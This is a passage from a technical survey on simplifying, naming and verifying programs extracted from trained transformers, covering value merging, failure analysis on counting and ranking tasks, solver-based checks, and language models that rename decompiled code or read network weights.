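Real-valued weights can be close without being equal, which suggests merging values whose rows are similar. For the classifier, the distance between two rows should measure how much swapping the values could affect the choice of label. Let w(u, c) be the weight that value u adds to label c, and let d(c) = w(u, c) − w(v, c) for another value v. Swapping u for v changes the lead of label t over label c by d(t) − d(c) in one direction or the other. The largest possible change is

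D(u, v) = max d(c) − min d(c).

If u adds exactly 5 more than v to every label, D is zero and the merge is exact. If d ranges from −0.1 to 0.4, the swap changes any lead by at most 0.5, so a label that leads by more than 0.5 can't change, as in the margin rule for deleting variables. If attention heads also copy the value into other records, the simplifier has to add up the changes from all the copies at each position.

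Suppose that only B-LOC and B-ORG compete in the six-value example, and that the values add 1.92, 1.88, −0.40, 0.15, −0.55 and 0.95 to B-LOC's lead. The simplifier replaces the amounts in each group with their midpoint.

| Largest shift allowed | Groups | Number of groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | {0}, {1}, {2}, {3}, {4}, {5} | 6 |
| 0.05 | {0, 1}, {2}, {3}, {4}, {5} | 5 |
| 0.10 | {0, 1}, {2, 4}, {3}, {5} | 4 |
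| 0.40 | {0, 1}, {2, 4}, {3, 5} | 3 |

All these merges stay within groups A, B and C, but a standard clustering method might merge values from different groups. K-means, for example, divides numbers into a chosen number of clusters so that each number is close to its cluster's average. With three clusters, the best solution for these numbers puts value 3 with 2 and 4. But head H selects position 1 for value 3 and position 4 for values 2 and 4, so merging them could make the head copy a different word. The size of that change does not depend on the distance between the classifier rows.

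There are more than 10²⁶ ways to divide 32 values into groups, so a simplifier can't try them all. *dtControl 2.0* (2021) describes a practical alternative for decision trees that represent control strategies. The method starts with each value in its own group and computes how merging each pair of groups would change impurity, a measure of how mixed the decisions in each branch are. It makes the best merge and repeats. A tolerance setting determines how much impurity may increase before merging stops. For extracted programs, D or the number of changed outputs could replace impurity.

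Statisticians have a similar problem with survey or insurance data that contains many categories. The algorithm in *Reducing the dimensionality and granularity in hierarchical categorical variables* (2024) merges categories whose effects on the outcome are similar enough. A program simplifier would compare effects on the program's answers instead of on the true labels, since it has to preserve the network's mistakes.

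Merging more groups makes the program easier to read but can make it less faithful, so it helps to record the changed outputs after each merge. On a set of test sentences, the simplifier can count the words whose label changes and the sentences with at least one change, which gives the match accuracy. It should also report the changed labels as a share of the words that the merged values could affect. If 40 labels change among 50,000 words, the share of all words is 0.08%, but if the merged values could affect only 400 of those words, the share of affected words is 10%.

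### What researchers have clustered so far

No published work appears to cluster category values across a whole Transformer Program. Friedman and colleagues' converter merges query values only within one predicate. Lai-Dang and colleagues mention simplification and summarization as possible future work. The nearest precedents are methods for recurrent networks, including MIPS, which turns clusters of hidden states into whole numbers.

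Most of this earlier work extracts finite automata and relies on what *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) calls the clustering hypothesis, which holds that when a network has learned a language that a finite automaton can recognize, its hidden states form clusters corresponding to the states of the smallest automaton for that language. Researchers have used many methods to find these clusters, including equal-sized partitions, hierarchical clustering, k-means and fuzzy clustering (*Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, 2020).

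The k-means baseline in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (2022) uses 20 clusters. The test languages need at most seven automaton states, and other numbers of clusters gave similar results. For each cluster and symbol, a majority vote among the cluster's hidden states determines the next cluster. If 90 hidden states move to one cluster and 10 to another, the automaton sends all 100 to the first. Partition refinement would split the original cluster instead. The vote gives a smaller automaton but discards the network's behavior in the other 10 cases.

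The clusters may also depend on the inputs. *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth* (2023) cites an earlier finding that clusters become unstable when the hidden states come from longer sequences. Values in a Transformer Program don't drift like this because they are discrete. But if the test sentences rarely use a value, they provide little evidence about the effect of merging it.

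### What to call V03

An automated tool that named the groups might call V03 `PREPOSITION` because four of its six printed members are prepositions. But three of those four are "at", "AT" and "At". Ignoring capitalization, the six members are four distinct words, and only "at" and "in" are prepositions. The average group has about 312 members, so these six may not be representative of the rest.

The name also suggests that the group includes other prepositions, but "during" is in V05. Even lowercase "in" is probably in another group. The lists are supposed to show the most common members, and V03's list doesn't include "in", although it is far more common in news text than "match" or "Saturday". If "in" is in another group, a reader who relied on the name would wrongly expect `attn_0_3` to favor B-LOC in the same way after "in", which is one of the most common words before a place name.

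Measuring how well a name fits takes several counts, because a few common words can dominate a large group. Suppose V03 had 300 members, including 12 prepositions, and that a sample of text gave these figures:

| What is counted | Result | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Members of V03 that are prepositions | 12 of 300 | 4% |
| Occurrences of V03 words that are prepositions | 4,000 of 5,000 | 80% |
| Occurrences of prepositions that belong to V03 | 4,000 of 20,000 | 20% |

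With these invented figures, `PREPOSITION` would describe most occurrences of V03 but few of its members, and the group would leave out most of the prepositions in the text. To explain the preference for B-LOC, the tool should also do a separate count of only the words just before a possible entity name, where `attn_0_3` can affect the choice between B-LOC and B-ORG. A group name that fits most of the text may fit poorly in those positions.

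"Saturday" and "match" may belong with "at" because place names often follow them in sports reports, as in "On Saturday Australia won". If so, `OFTEN_BEFORE_PLACE` might be a better name for the group, since it would cover more of the members. To check that the name holds for Reuters articles, the tool would have to count the words that follow each member.

It is safer to keep the name V03 and add a comment with the most frequent members, the counts and the main exceptions, because a new name would also appear wherever the program copies the value. The output of `attn_0_3` takes its values from `Var3`, so a debugger that showed V03 as `PREPOSITION` would wrongly report that a preposition came before "BOSTON" in "Saturday BOSTON".

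## Counting and ranking programs whose parts are clear and whose whole is not

The values of `Var3` were hard to name because their members had no obvious theme. Variables in a counting program are much easier to name. For example, one might hold the number of 4s in the input, which a reader can check with a few lines of code. But Lee and colleagues found programs where the obvious summary of the whole program is false even though such a name is correct.

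### Single tokens and whole answers

Lee and colleagues' audit covers nine tasks. Friedman and colleagues used seven of them. The other two, addition and addition with hints (where a letter precedes each digit), come from *Learning Transformer Programs even better*, a reproduction study by Oosterlaar, Beekman and colleagues. Lee and colleagues also took their range of network sizes from that study: one to four layers, each with 2, 4, 8 or 16 heads and 2, 4 or 8 lookup tables, for a total of 48 configurations. They trained each configuration on every task with five random seeds, which produced 2,160 networks.

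Earlier studies reported token accuracy, the share of output positions that are right. Lee and colleagues also counted how often every scored position in an answer was right. These are the results for the best network they selected for each task:

| Task | Tokens correct (%) | Whole answers correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Counting copies of each token | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Sorting | 100.00 | 100.00 |
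| Reversal | 99.96 | 99.79 |
| One kind of bracket | 99.89 | 98.60 |
| Two kinds of brackets | 99.35 | 95.75 |
| Double histogram | 98.41 | 97.45 |
| Addition with hints | 91.52 | 39.66 |
| Ranking tokens by frequency | 82.89 | 16.45 |
| Addition | 75.12 | 2.73 |

If every answer had four scored positions and exactly one was wrong, token accuracy would be 75% and no answer would be entirely correct. The addition network's results are close to this.

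Most networks did worse than the selected ones. Across the five seeds, whole-answer accuracy ranged from 32.0% to 97.5% for the double histogram and from 6.7% to 19.1% for frequency ranking. Three of the five addition networks got no answer completely right.

The two perfect scores were measured on a sample of inputs, so they don't rule out errors on others. Given six 3s, the sorting program returns 1, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3. The counting program also fails on an input made of a single repeated value, for a reason visible in its code.

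### Seven copies of 4

The counting task, also called histogram, asks for the number of times each value occurs, so 1, 5, 1, 2 becomes 2, 1, 2, 1. Inputs contain one to seven values drawn from six symbols. The program that Lee and colleagues examined has four layers with two heads and two lookup tables each. Without the branches for other values, the head that counts 4s amounts to this:

```
matches = select(tokens, tokens, both_are_4)
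num_attn_0_0_outputs = aggregate_sum(matches, ones)
```

If the input is seven 4s, each position selects all seven, so `num_attn_0_0_outputs` is correctly 7 everywhere. But the program then outputs 6 everywhere.

The program can't output 7 because its classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, 1 to 6. The converter took these labels from the training data, in which no value occurred seven times. Only six of the 335,922 possible inputs contain seven copies of one value, so a training set of 16,000 inputs drawn uniformly would include none of the six about 75% of the time.

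A simple invented classifier shows why a count of 7 might be labeled 6 when label 7 is unavailable. Suppose that, for a count of n, label c gets the score 2cn − c². The label equal to the count then always scores highest if it is available. For a count of 7, labels 5, 6 and 7 score 45, 48 and 49, so without label 7 the classifier picks 6. The real classifier adds up more variables, but it also has to turn a count into a choice between labels.

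On this input, `occurrences` would be an accurate name for `num_attn_0_0_outputs`. The matching summary of the program, "returns the number of times each value occurs", is false for at least the six inputs that need a 7. A reader could check every line of the head's counting code, find it correct, and still miss this error, because the labels are in a separate file of classifier weights.

After Lee and colleagues added training examples with larger counts and retrained the network with five seeds, all five new networks answered every one of the 335,922 inputs correctly. The summary is now true of the answers, but it would be a mistake to read it as an account of how the program gets them. Lee and colleagues traced one of the retrained programs on the seven 4s and added up the scores at the first position:

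| Contribution | Answer 6 | Answer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Count of 4s, which is 7 | 8.769 | −7.019 |
| Sum of the counts, which is 49 | 102.845 | 192.605 |
| Everything else | −57.205 | −117.785 |
| Total | 54.409 | 67.800 |

The count itself puts the wrong answer almost 16 points ahead of 7. The program still answers 7 because a later head adds up the seven counts, and that sum puts 7 ahead by almost 90 points. The description "counts the copies and outputs the count" therefore predicts the correct output for this input but misstates how the program produces it.

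### A correct count and a wrong rank

In frequency ranking, the task is to list each distinct value once, from most to least frequent, with ties going to the value that appears first in the input. For 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the right answer is 4, 3, 1, but the program that Lee and colleagues traced returns 4, 4, 1.

This is the program whose scores illustrated the margin rule for deleting variables. The variable in question comes from a head that looks for 4s at output positions 1 and 2. It finds four, which is correct, and the classifier multiplies that count by one weight for each possible answer. At the second position, the scores are:

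| Contribution | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything else | 15.894 | 15.797 |
| Count of 4s, which is 4 | −8.584 | −1.445 |
| Total | 7.310 | 14.353 |

Without the count, 3 would be slightly ahead of 4. The count lowers both scores, but it lowers the score for 3 by 7.139 more, so 4 wins. Answer 1, with a total of 10.887, also scores higher than the right answer.

The weights look less strange at the first output position, where 4 is the right answer. The count there is also four, so the variable again favors 4 over 3 by 7.139. A numerical variable has the same weights at every position, so a large number of 4s can't be evidence for 4 at rank one and against it at rank two. To make up for this at the second position, the other variables would need to favor 3 by more than 7.139, but they favor it by only 0.097.

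"Number of 4s in the input" is therefore an accurate name for this variable at the first two positions, but it doesn't show which answer the variable favors. Each 4 lowers the score for 4 by about 0.36, though a reader might guess from the name that it raises that score. More importantly, each 4 lowers the score for 3 by about 2.15.

The table also doesn't show what would happen without the head, because later components may read the count too, as Lee and colleagues point out.

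Lee and colleagues then trained new frequency-ranking networks on more data, with many more ties. One of the resulting programs returns 4, 1, 1 for the same input. Its corresponding head counts copies of the input value at the current position. The second input value is 3, so at the second output position the head correctly counts two 3s. That count subtracts 8.129 from the score for 3, the right answer, and adds 2.142 to the score for 1, so 3 loses its lead of 5.536 and is no longer the output. Answer 1 ends with 13.77100 and answer 4 with 13.76628, so a simplifier that rounded the totals to two decimals would create a tie.

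The retrained network that Lee and colleagues selected gets 57.60% of whole answers right, compared with 16.45% before. These figures don't isolate the effect of the extra ties, because the network's variables also have more possible values, the training set is larger, and the test inputs contain more ties too.

### Ninety-six parts

The two frequency-ranking programs have 2,145 and 2,022 lines, including comments and blank lines but not the classifier weights. Each program has four layers, with sixteen heads and eight lookup tables per layer, for a total of 96 learned components. Lee and colleagues say they explained particular answers but did not recover either program's full ranking algorithm.

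Oosterlaar and colleagues found the logic of Friedman and colleagues' 300-line sorting program hard to understand, and the flow of information in their own programs too difficult to follow on a large scale. They say their inexperience with RASP may be part of the reason. Lee and colleagues had more tools, including a solver and complete score tables, but still explained only single inputs.

Friedman and colleagues anticipated this when they suggested reading larger programs as collections of separately interpretable functions instead of as one algorithm. One such function is a head in their sorting program that searches the input for a 1 for output positions 1 and 2, and for a 4 for positions 3 to 6. If it finds the number, the classifier raises that number's score. This is a sensible heuristic, because small values belong near the start of a sorted list and large ones near the end. But an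 input of six 4s needs a 4 at position 1, where the head searches for a 1 and finds none, and an input of six 1s needs a 1 at position 6, where it searches for a 4. Whether the program sorts these inputs correctly depends on its other components.

Reading a program as a collection can describe its parts fairly, but it gives no basis for summarizing the whole. Suppose someone wrote a true sentence about each of the 96 components in a frequency-ranking program. If the classifier weights changed, every sentence would still be true, but the program might give different answers, so the sentences can't determine its output. Adding the weights to the description would determine the output in principle, but a reader would still have to work out the combined effect of 96 computed variables, the token and the position on every input, which is the original problem.

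This matters for any tool that summarizes each function and then summarizes the summaries, as a language model might. Many of the 96 sentences would probably mention counts, and a reader could easily conclude that the program ranks values by frequency. Lee and colleagues trained it to do that, but for the selected network in the first table, the conclusion is false for about 84% of the test inputs. A reader who infers what the whole program does from its parts is filling a gap in the evidence with a guess about its purpose, and this is most tempting when the parts look sensible.

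The attempt to repair the sorting networks shows that correctly diagnosing one failure may reveal little about the others. Inputs with many equal values caused errors, so Lee and colleagues added more of them to the training data, as they had for counting. All five retrained networks could then sort six equal values, but the average number of failures on the 19,530 possible inputs rose from 11 to about 48. After five more recipes, and about 30 retraining runs in total, one network had no failures. Someone who understood how the networks sort might have predicted this, but knowing which inputs failed was not enough to do so.

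### Searching for wrong answers

A summary such as "ranks values by frequency" describes a program's outputs, so a computer can test it even if nobody understands the algorithm. Lee and colleagues did this by checking programs' outputs against a definition of the task.

They did this partly with Z3, a solver that takes logical and arithmetic constraints and either finds values that satisfy all of them or proves that none exist. The constraints described the network's operations, its classifier weights and the allowed inputs of one length, and required an answer that breaks the task's rules. Any solution therefore included an input that the network should get wrong. Lee and colleagues then ran the extracted Python on that input, because the constraints might misrepresent the program. If the Python answer was right, they excluded the input and searched again, up to twenty times.

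If Z3 proves that no solution exists, the program is correct at that length, provided the constraints describe both the program and the task accurately. The constraints for frequency ranking require every distinct value to appear and the counts never to increase, but they don't check the order of tied values. An answer that breaks these rules is a real failure, but a program could pass and still order ties incorrectly.

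The search slows quickly as inputs get longer. For a double-histogram program, Z3 took 5,923 seconds (about 100 minutes) to rule out errors on inputs of length seven (a start marker and six values). At length eight, it had not finished after eight hours. Lee and colleagues then ran the Python program on all 279,936 inputs of that length and found no errors. Length seven has 46,656 inputs, so Z3 covered about eight per second, and running the program might have been faster there too.

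A solver is more useful when there are too many inputs to list. The two-bracket task has 4¹⁵ possible inputs, more than a billion, and the solver found one that a program gets wrong. The program correctly marks the string as invalid at a mismatched closing bracket, then marks it as valid but incomplete at the next symbol, even though no later symbol can repair the mismatch. The solver ran out of time on a deeper network trained on the same task.

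Much smaller programs are easier to verify. In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) study C-RASP, a variant of RASP based on counting. Their program for checking whether brackets of one kind are balanced has four rules. Two count the opening and closing brackets so far, another marks any position where the closing brackets outnumber the opening ones, and the last accepts the string if there are no such positions and the counts are equal. They translate C-RASP programs into Lustre, a language for embedded systems, and verify them with the Kind 2 checker, which can call Z3. Finding and verifying a program took at most 300 seconds for each benchmark. A successful check covers inputs of every length, though no method can succeed on every C-RASP program.

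These programs came from the literature or from a search guided by examples, not from the weights of a trained network, so the short times don't show that the same tools could handle 96 learned components. The times do suggest simplifying an extracted program before trying to verify it. A proof about the simplified program also holds for the original on the same domain if the simplification is exact. If it is approximate, the original may still fail on inputs where the two differ.

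The counting task has few enough inputs to check them all. Lee and colleagues ran all 335,922 through a second network with the same configuration as the program traced above but a different random seed. It got 42 wrong. Six of these were the inputs with seven equal values. In the other 36, one value occurred six times, and the missing label can't explain those errors because label 6 was available. Each of the six symbols occurs exactly six times in 36 inputs, so the network may have failed whenever one particular symbol occurred six times, although the match could be a coincidence.

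A test set would probably have missed all of this. If it held 2,000 different inputs drawn uniformly from the domain, the chance of including none of the 42 would be about

(1 − 2,000/335,922)⁴² ≈ 0.78.

A network with 42 known errors would get a perfect score on 78% of such test sets. A network that failed only on the six inputs that need a 7 would get one on 96%. These percentages would change if the generator chose short inputs more often, but a perfect score on a sample this small is weak evidence for an unqualified summary.

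### Accuracy lost at discretization

All of these checks concern the discretized network or its code, which can be far less accurate than the soft network. Lee and colleagues saved one addition network after 71 rounds of training. The soft network got 90.50% of whole answers right at that point, but the program they extracted from the same weights got the answer digits right on 14.16% of 5,000 examples.

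The soft network's score covers the digits and the filler after the answer, while the program's score covers only the digits. The program therefore had fewer positions to get right, so the difference in scoring can't explain its lower result.

If both figures hold for the same kind of input, the soft network is right and the program wrong on at least 90.50 − 14.16 = 76.34% of inputs, so their match accuracy is at most about 24%. An accurate summary of the code would therefore describe the soft network poorly, even though the program and the network have the same learned weights.

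The timing explains part of the loss. Training ran for 500 rounds, and if the temperature followed the usual schedule from 3.0 to 0.01, it was still about 1.3 at round 71. At that temperature, heads may blend several variables. Lee and colleagues therefore judge programs by the weights at the end of training, when little blending remains. But by then this network got 56.12% of whole answers right, so training towards discrete choices also lowered its accuracy.

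Lee and colleagues retrained five double-histogram networks on a controlled mix of inputs with small and large counts. All five soft networks exceeded 99.89% at some point in training, but their final programs varied widely, getting 32.01%, 77.28%, 92.10%, 96.90% and 100% of whole answers right.

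## Language models that rename and comment decompiled software

Simplification shortens an extracted program but leaves variable names like `attn_0_3_outputs` unchanged. An obvious next step is to ask a language model to rename the variables and summarize the code. Nobody appears to have published an experiment doing this with a program extracted from a trained transformer. The readable labels in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* come from a fixed library of primitives, and Friedman and colleagues explained their example programs themselves.

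People who analyze compiled software have a similar problem and increasingly use language models to solve it. Researchers in that field can usually get the source code of their test programs, so they can compare a suggested name with the programmer's original name and run the program's tests on the rewritten code.

### What a decompiler can't recover

A compiler translates source code into machine code, which doesn't need comments or variable names. A decompiler such as Ghidra translates machine code back into something like C, but it has to invent the names. It might call a function `FUN_00101169`, its first input `param_1` and an integer variable `iVar1`. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Large Language Models*, Shang, Fu and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark that pairs such functions with their source code and written summaries, to score a model's names and summaries against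 them.

Names are only part of what gets lost. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FidelityGPT*, list six kinds of distortion in decompiled code:

- pointer arithmetic where the source simply indexes an array
- text that appears as integers or references
- rearranged loops and conditions
- redundant variables and assignments
- unexpected return values
- symbols that don't match their types, including functions specific to one compiler

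Several of these have counterparts in extracted programs. Category codes such as 4 and 13 resemble text that has turned into integers, fifteen branches for "previous position" resemble a rearranged loop, and duplicate heads resemble redundant variables.

But an extracted program has no earlier, cleaner version that it could be distorting. An oddity like the in-context program's exception at position 9 might, in decompiled code, be an artifact that a language model should repair. Here the network actually behaves that way, so repairing the exception would make the extracted program less faithful.

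### Renaming and rewriting

Renaming variables can't change a program's behavior as long as every occurrence of a variable gets the same new name and no new name clashes with another. An exception is a program that also uses its variable names as text. For example, if it looks up classifier weights in a separate file by variable name, the names in that file have to change too.

A short script can check whether a language model has only renamed things. It parses both versions into syntax trees, which represent the code as nested operations and leave out spacing and comments. It deletes any documentation strings, since Python keeps those in the tree. Then, within each function, it replaces every name that the program defines with a number, in order of first appearance, and compares the trees. Take the three-line program left over from the simplification example:

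```
p = select(positions, positions, previous)
a = aggregate(p, tokens)
output = table_5[a]
```

Suppose a model renames `p` to `source` and `a` to `previous_token`. Both versions then reduce to the same code:

```
v1 = select(positions, positions, previous)
v2 = aggregate(v1, tokens)
v3 = table_5[v2]
```

If the model had used `previous_token` for both variables, the second line would have begun with `v1`, and the check would have failed. That clash is harmless, because nothing reads `p` again, but the check doesn't need to determine this. The check must not change the names of library functions, or it would accept a version that swapped `select` and `aggregate`.

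The numbers matter as well. If the script replaced every variable with the same placeholder, it would accept code that mixed its variables up.

The check confirms that the model has changed only the annotation, but a name can pass it and still be wrong, as `previous_token` did in the in-context program.

A model allowed to rewrite code might merge two branches or drop a condition, and its version will fail the syntax-tree check even if it behaves identically. To establish that it does, someone has to run both versions or prove them equivalent. *SoK* (Kohli, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a survey and evaluation of language models that recover source code, describes two systems that partly separate these risks. SK2Decompile uses one model to recover the code's structure and another to choose names. In DeGPT, a model proposes edits and a semantic check can reject any of them.

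### Do the names come from the code?

Even when a name fits, the model may not have derived it from the code. A model that sees a loop over an array might call a variable `count` because variables in such loops often have that name. Asjad (2026), in *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code*, tried to distinguish names derived from the code from names that are merely common by damaging the code and checking whether the names got worse.

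The experiment used 25 textbook functions and 20 new ones. Asjad wrote the new functions after fixing the analysis plan and kept them unpublished so that no existing model could have memorized them. He compiled the textbook functions at five optimization levels, which control how aggressively the compiler rearranges code, and the new ones at two. Ghidra then decompiled the machine code without the original names. For each function, Asjad asked Claude Sonnet 5 once to replace the generic names, restore types where possible and add comments. Restoring types goes beyond renaming, so the output could in principle behave differently from the decompiled code.

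Each of the 25 textbook functions came with a test of its behavior. The table shows how many recompiled and passed their tests at each level.

| Optimization level | Ghidra's version | Claude's version |
|---|---|---|
| -O0 (none) | 17 | 17 |
| -O1 | 16 | 16 |
| -O2 | 17 | 16 |
| -O3 | 17 | 16 |
| -Os (for size) | 10 | 10 |
| Total, out of 125 | 77 | 75 |

The two versions gave different results in only four cases, so Claude's version must have failed in three where Ghidra's passed and passed in one where Ghidra's failed. New damage could show up only in the 77 cases where Ghidra's version passed, because the other 48 had failed before the model changed them. The small number of differences is therefore limited evidence that the changes were nearly harmless. Asjad draws no conclusion from the comparison.

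His first measurement had put Claude's version about 20 points behind because of errors in the test software. The software couldn't link functions the model had renamed, and it mishandled comments the model had added, so the model lost points for following instructions. Anyone who tests renamed extracted programs could make the same mistake.

Readability improved much more clearly. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated the usefulness of the textbook code at 1.46 out of 5 before the changes and 4.89 after. On a sample of 20 pairs, a human volunteer also preferred the changed code, but by 1.25 points, compared with the model's 3.45.

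Asjad scored the names by pairing them with the original ones in order of declaration and measuring how similar each pair was in meaning, using a model that turns words into vectors. Unrelated names also get a positive score, so he calculated a chance level by comparing the generated names with the originals from other functions. He also scored acceptable synonyms, such as `counter` for `count`, to estimate how high a good set of names could realistically score.

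| | Textbook functions | New functions |
|---|---|---|
| Ghidra's names | 0.239 | 0.222 |
| Chance level for Claude's names | 0.257 | 0.237 |
| Claude's names | 0.367 | 0.309 |
| Acceptable synonyms | 0.428 | 0.435 |

On a scale where 0% is chance and 100% is the score of acceptable synonyms, Claude's names scored about 64% on the textbook functions and 36% on the new ones. This is consistent with the idea that familiar code is easier to name, but the planned statistical tests were inconclusive about whether the two groups differ.

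### The memorization floor

Asjad then asked the model to name the same functions from damaged input. If the model needs the missing information to choose its names, most of the improvement should disappear. He calls the improvement that remains a memorization floor.

He damaged the input in two ways. The milder method shuffled Ghidra's names consistently, so that every `iVar1` might become `local_c`. This is a pure renaming, which preserves the program but removes the hints about types in prefixes like `iVar`, for an integer. The harsher method, scrambling, chose a new name separately for each occurrence. A loop might then start one variable, test a second and increase a third, so a reader could no longer follow a value through the code. (This is the case that a syntax-tree check with identical placeholders would miss.)

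Asjad first ran only the consistent shuffle, and a full draft of his paper treated it as if it broke the links between variables. He then measured how many pairs of occurrences that had shared a name still shared one. The consistent shuffle kept 100% of these pairs, and scrambling kept 28%, about what would be expected by chance.

The next table shows how much of the naming score depended on each kind of information, with 95% intervals in brackets. A positive number means that removing the information made the names worse.

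| Information removed | Textbook functions | New functions |
|---|---|---|
| Type prefixes | −0.005 [−0.052, 0.039] | 0.019 [−0.004, 0.042] |
| Links between occurrences | −0.003 [−0.064, 0.064] | −0.020 [−0.049, 0.008] |
| Both | −0.008 [−0.053, 0.043] | −0.001 [−0.034, 0.030] |

None of the effects is distinguishable from zero. Asjad repeated the experiment with Gemini 3.6 Flash and again found no detectable effect in any of the six comparisons.

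One of the new functions has variables originally called `values`, `count`, `total` and `index`. Given the intact code, Claude left the first two as `param_1` and `param_2` and called the others `running_sum` and `index`. Given the scrambled code, it chose `arr`, `count`, `result` and `i`, which are arguably better.

The result is weaker than the phrase "memorization floor" suggests. Scrambling leaves the operations, constants and loops intact, so the model could still infer `count` from code that adds 1 to something. Asjad acknowledges this and says that a further experiment would have to damage the operations while keeping the names. The model also can't have memorized the new functions, although it may have used patterns learned from similar code.

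The measurement is also imprecise compared with the improvement it is meant to explain. On the new functions, Claude's names scored 0.087 higher than Ghidra's. A repeat run was less precise than the first, so Asjad claims only that he would have detected an effect larger than 0.056, almost two thirds of that improvement. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that the model ignored the links between variables, but it does show that good names and high readability scores are poor evidence that the model followed them.

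### Readable code that does something else

When a model rewrites the code itself, it can also get the behavior wrong. *Decaf* (Shypula, Bastani and Schwartz, 2026) gives the example of a function that splits a number into two factors. The function tries successive values of x, divides the number by x to get y, and stops when x is at least as large as y and their product equals the original number. LLM4Decompile, a language model trained for decompilation, produced a shorter version that omits the check on the product. Both versions return 4 and 3 for 12, but for 7 the original returns 7 and 1 while the shorter version returns 3 and 2. Ghidra's version is correct, though it has names like `iVar2` and a jump out of the loop.

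Shypula and colleagues compared several systems on 1,000 functions from open-source software, compiled at -O2 with their names removed. They measured how far each system's output was from the original source text, as a percentage of the length of the longer text.

| System | Compiles (%) | Passes tests (%) | Distance from source (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghidra, with missing declarations added | 92.8 | 80.3 | 70.7 |
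| LLM4Decompile | 43.1 | 24.0 | 61.2 |
| Idioms | 60.5 | 26.0 | 62.2 |
| Decaf, one attempt | 95.4 | 59.1 | 59.2 |
| Decaf, best of 32 attempts | 99.8 | 83.9 | 55.5 |

When code doesn't compile, the reader at least knows something is wrong. Decaf's single attempts almost always compiled, but 36% of them compiled and failed the tests. Their text was closer to the original than Ghidra's output was, so a reader might well have trusted them more.

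Decaf reduces these errors by generating 32 versions, recompiling them, and using another language model to pick the one whose machine code best matches the original. The chosen versions were correct more often and closer to the source code.

Kohli and colleagues found a sharper conflict between correctness and readability. They tested eight methods on 45,000 samples, made by compiling 500 functions for nine kinds of processor at five optimization levels, with and without their original names. Their readability score combines 31 features of the code, and the table shows how much each method improved that score over Ghidra's output.

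| Method | Passes tests (%) | Readability gain |
|---|---|---|
| Agent4Decompile | 58 | 0.05 |
| FidelityGPT | 35 | 0.42 |
| SK2Decompile | 33 | 0.33 |
| DeGPT | 25 | 0.31 |

Agent4Decompile repeatedly repairs its code in response to errors. To isolate the effect of these repairs, Kohli and colleagues gave a model's first attempt back to it with the compiler's error messages. The share of functions that passed their tests rose by 25.5% relative to the first attempt, but the readability gain fell by 18.3% because the model added defensive code to make its output compile. When they asked a model to review the code without compiler feedback, the share of functions that passed rose by 8.5% and the readability gain rose by 13.8%.

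The two studies are compatible, because Decaf chooses among complete attempts instead of patching one, and it measures similarity to the source, not readability. For extracted programs, choosing looks more promising than patching. A language model could propose many rewrites, and a script could run each against the extracted program on every input in a small domain. This would test correctness more directly than Decaf can from machine code, but it would not test the names.

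### Models that read weights directly

Some researchers have had a model write code directly from a network's weights, without first extracting a program. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) made an early attempt in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*. They generated about 533,000 random RASP programs of 5 to 12 lines, compiled them into transformers with Tracr, and trained another transformer to predict each program from the corresponding weights. This model takes each weight matrix as one input token and writes each line of code as four tokens, one for the operation and three for its inputs.

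They tested the model on 1,000 further programs in two ways. In one test, it predicted each token given the correct preceding tokens. In the other, it continued from its own output, as it would in real use.

| Result | Given the correct beginning (%) | Working alone (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to the original program | 30 | 26 |
| Runs without a compilation error | 60 | 91 |
| Equivalent to the original program | 41 | 73 |

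The paper's abstract combines the better figure from each test, reporting more than 30% exact reproductions and more than 70% equivalent programs. A user would get the results in the second column. Working alone, the model wrote an equivalent but different program in 47% of cases. In one, it replaced negative numbers with zero where the original took absolute values, which made no difference because the variable was never negative. Another 18% of its programs ran but computed something different from the original.

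Thurnherr and Riesen point out that Tracr's weights are sparse and orderly, unlike those of trained networks. They also don't consider the model's output readable, because a person may need minutes to work out what one of these short programs does. The model recovers the operations but not the purpose of the variables.

In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) come closer to producing named code. They asked two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, to translate a small network that plays the game Breakout into Python. The models could analyze the network's weights but not run it. Both models' programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

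GPT-6 Astra had written this network by choosing the weights and had described the design, so Goworek and colleagues could compare the explanations with that description. Both models correctly found that two units track the ball's direction, four predict where it will land, and the network ignores the bricks. In a version of the test that didn't mention the game, Claude still named the ball and the paddle. Translations of weaker networks written by language models also reproduced the networks' mistakes.

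This success may not extend to trained networks. The Breakout network is not a transformer, and only 815 of its 20,486 weights are nonzero, whereas nearly all the weights in a trained network are. When Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games of their own design, GPT-6 Astra worked out where things were on the board but mostly missed how the games worked. It often named a familiar game that didn't fit.

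Ahmed (2026) gives a cleaner example of naming from memory in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*. Claude Opus 5.5 received the weights of small image classifiers as text and had no tools. One classifier used CIFAR-10, a public set of pictures in ten categories. In the standard category order, the vehicles are outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9. Claude found that these outputs belonged together and recognized the dataset.

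Ahmed then moved the vehicles to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7, without changing how well the network worked. Claude correctly grouped the four outputs in their new places but named them according to the standard order, taking output 2 for birds, for example, when it now stood for airplanes. Claude was wrong about every pair of categories it interpreted. Ahmed ran this test only once, like most of the others, but the error is easy to diagnose because Claude got the grouping from the weights and couldn't have got the names there.

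### Naming without an original

Asjad's similarity scores can't be calculated for an extracted program, because no programmer ever chose names for variables such as `attn_0_3_outputs`. One substitute is to write a RASP program with sensible names, compile it with Tracr, remove the names and ask a model to restore them. This would at least test whether the model can name select and aggregate operations. But every variable in a compiled program has a purpose, whereas a trained network may contain a head that helps on some inputs and hurts on others, and there may be no short name that fits such a head.

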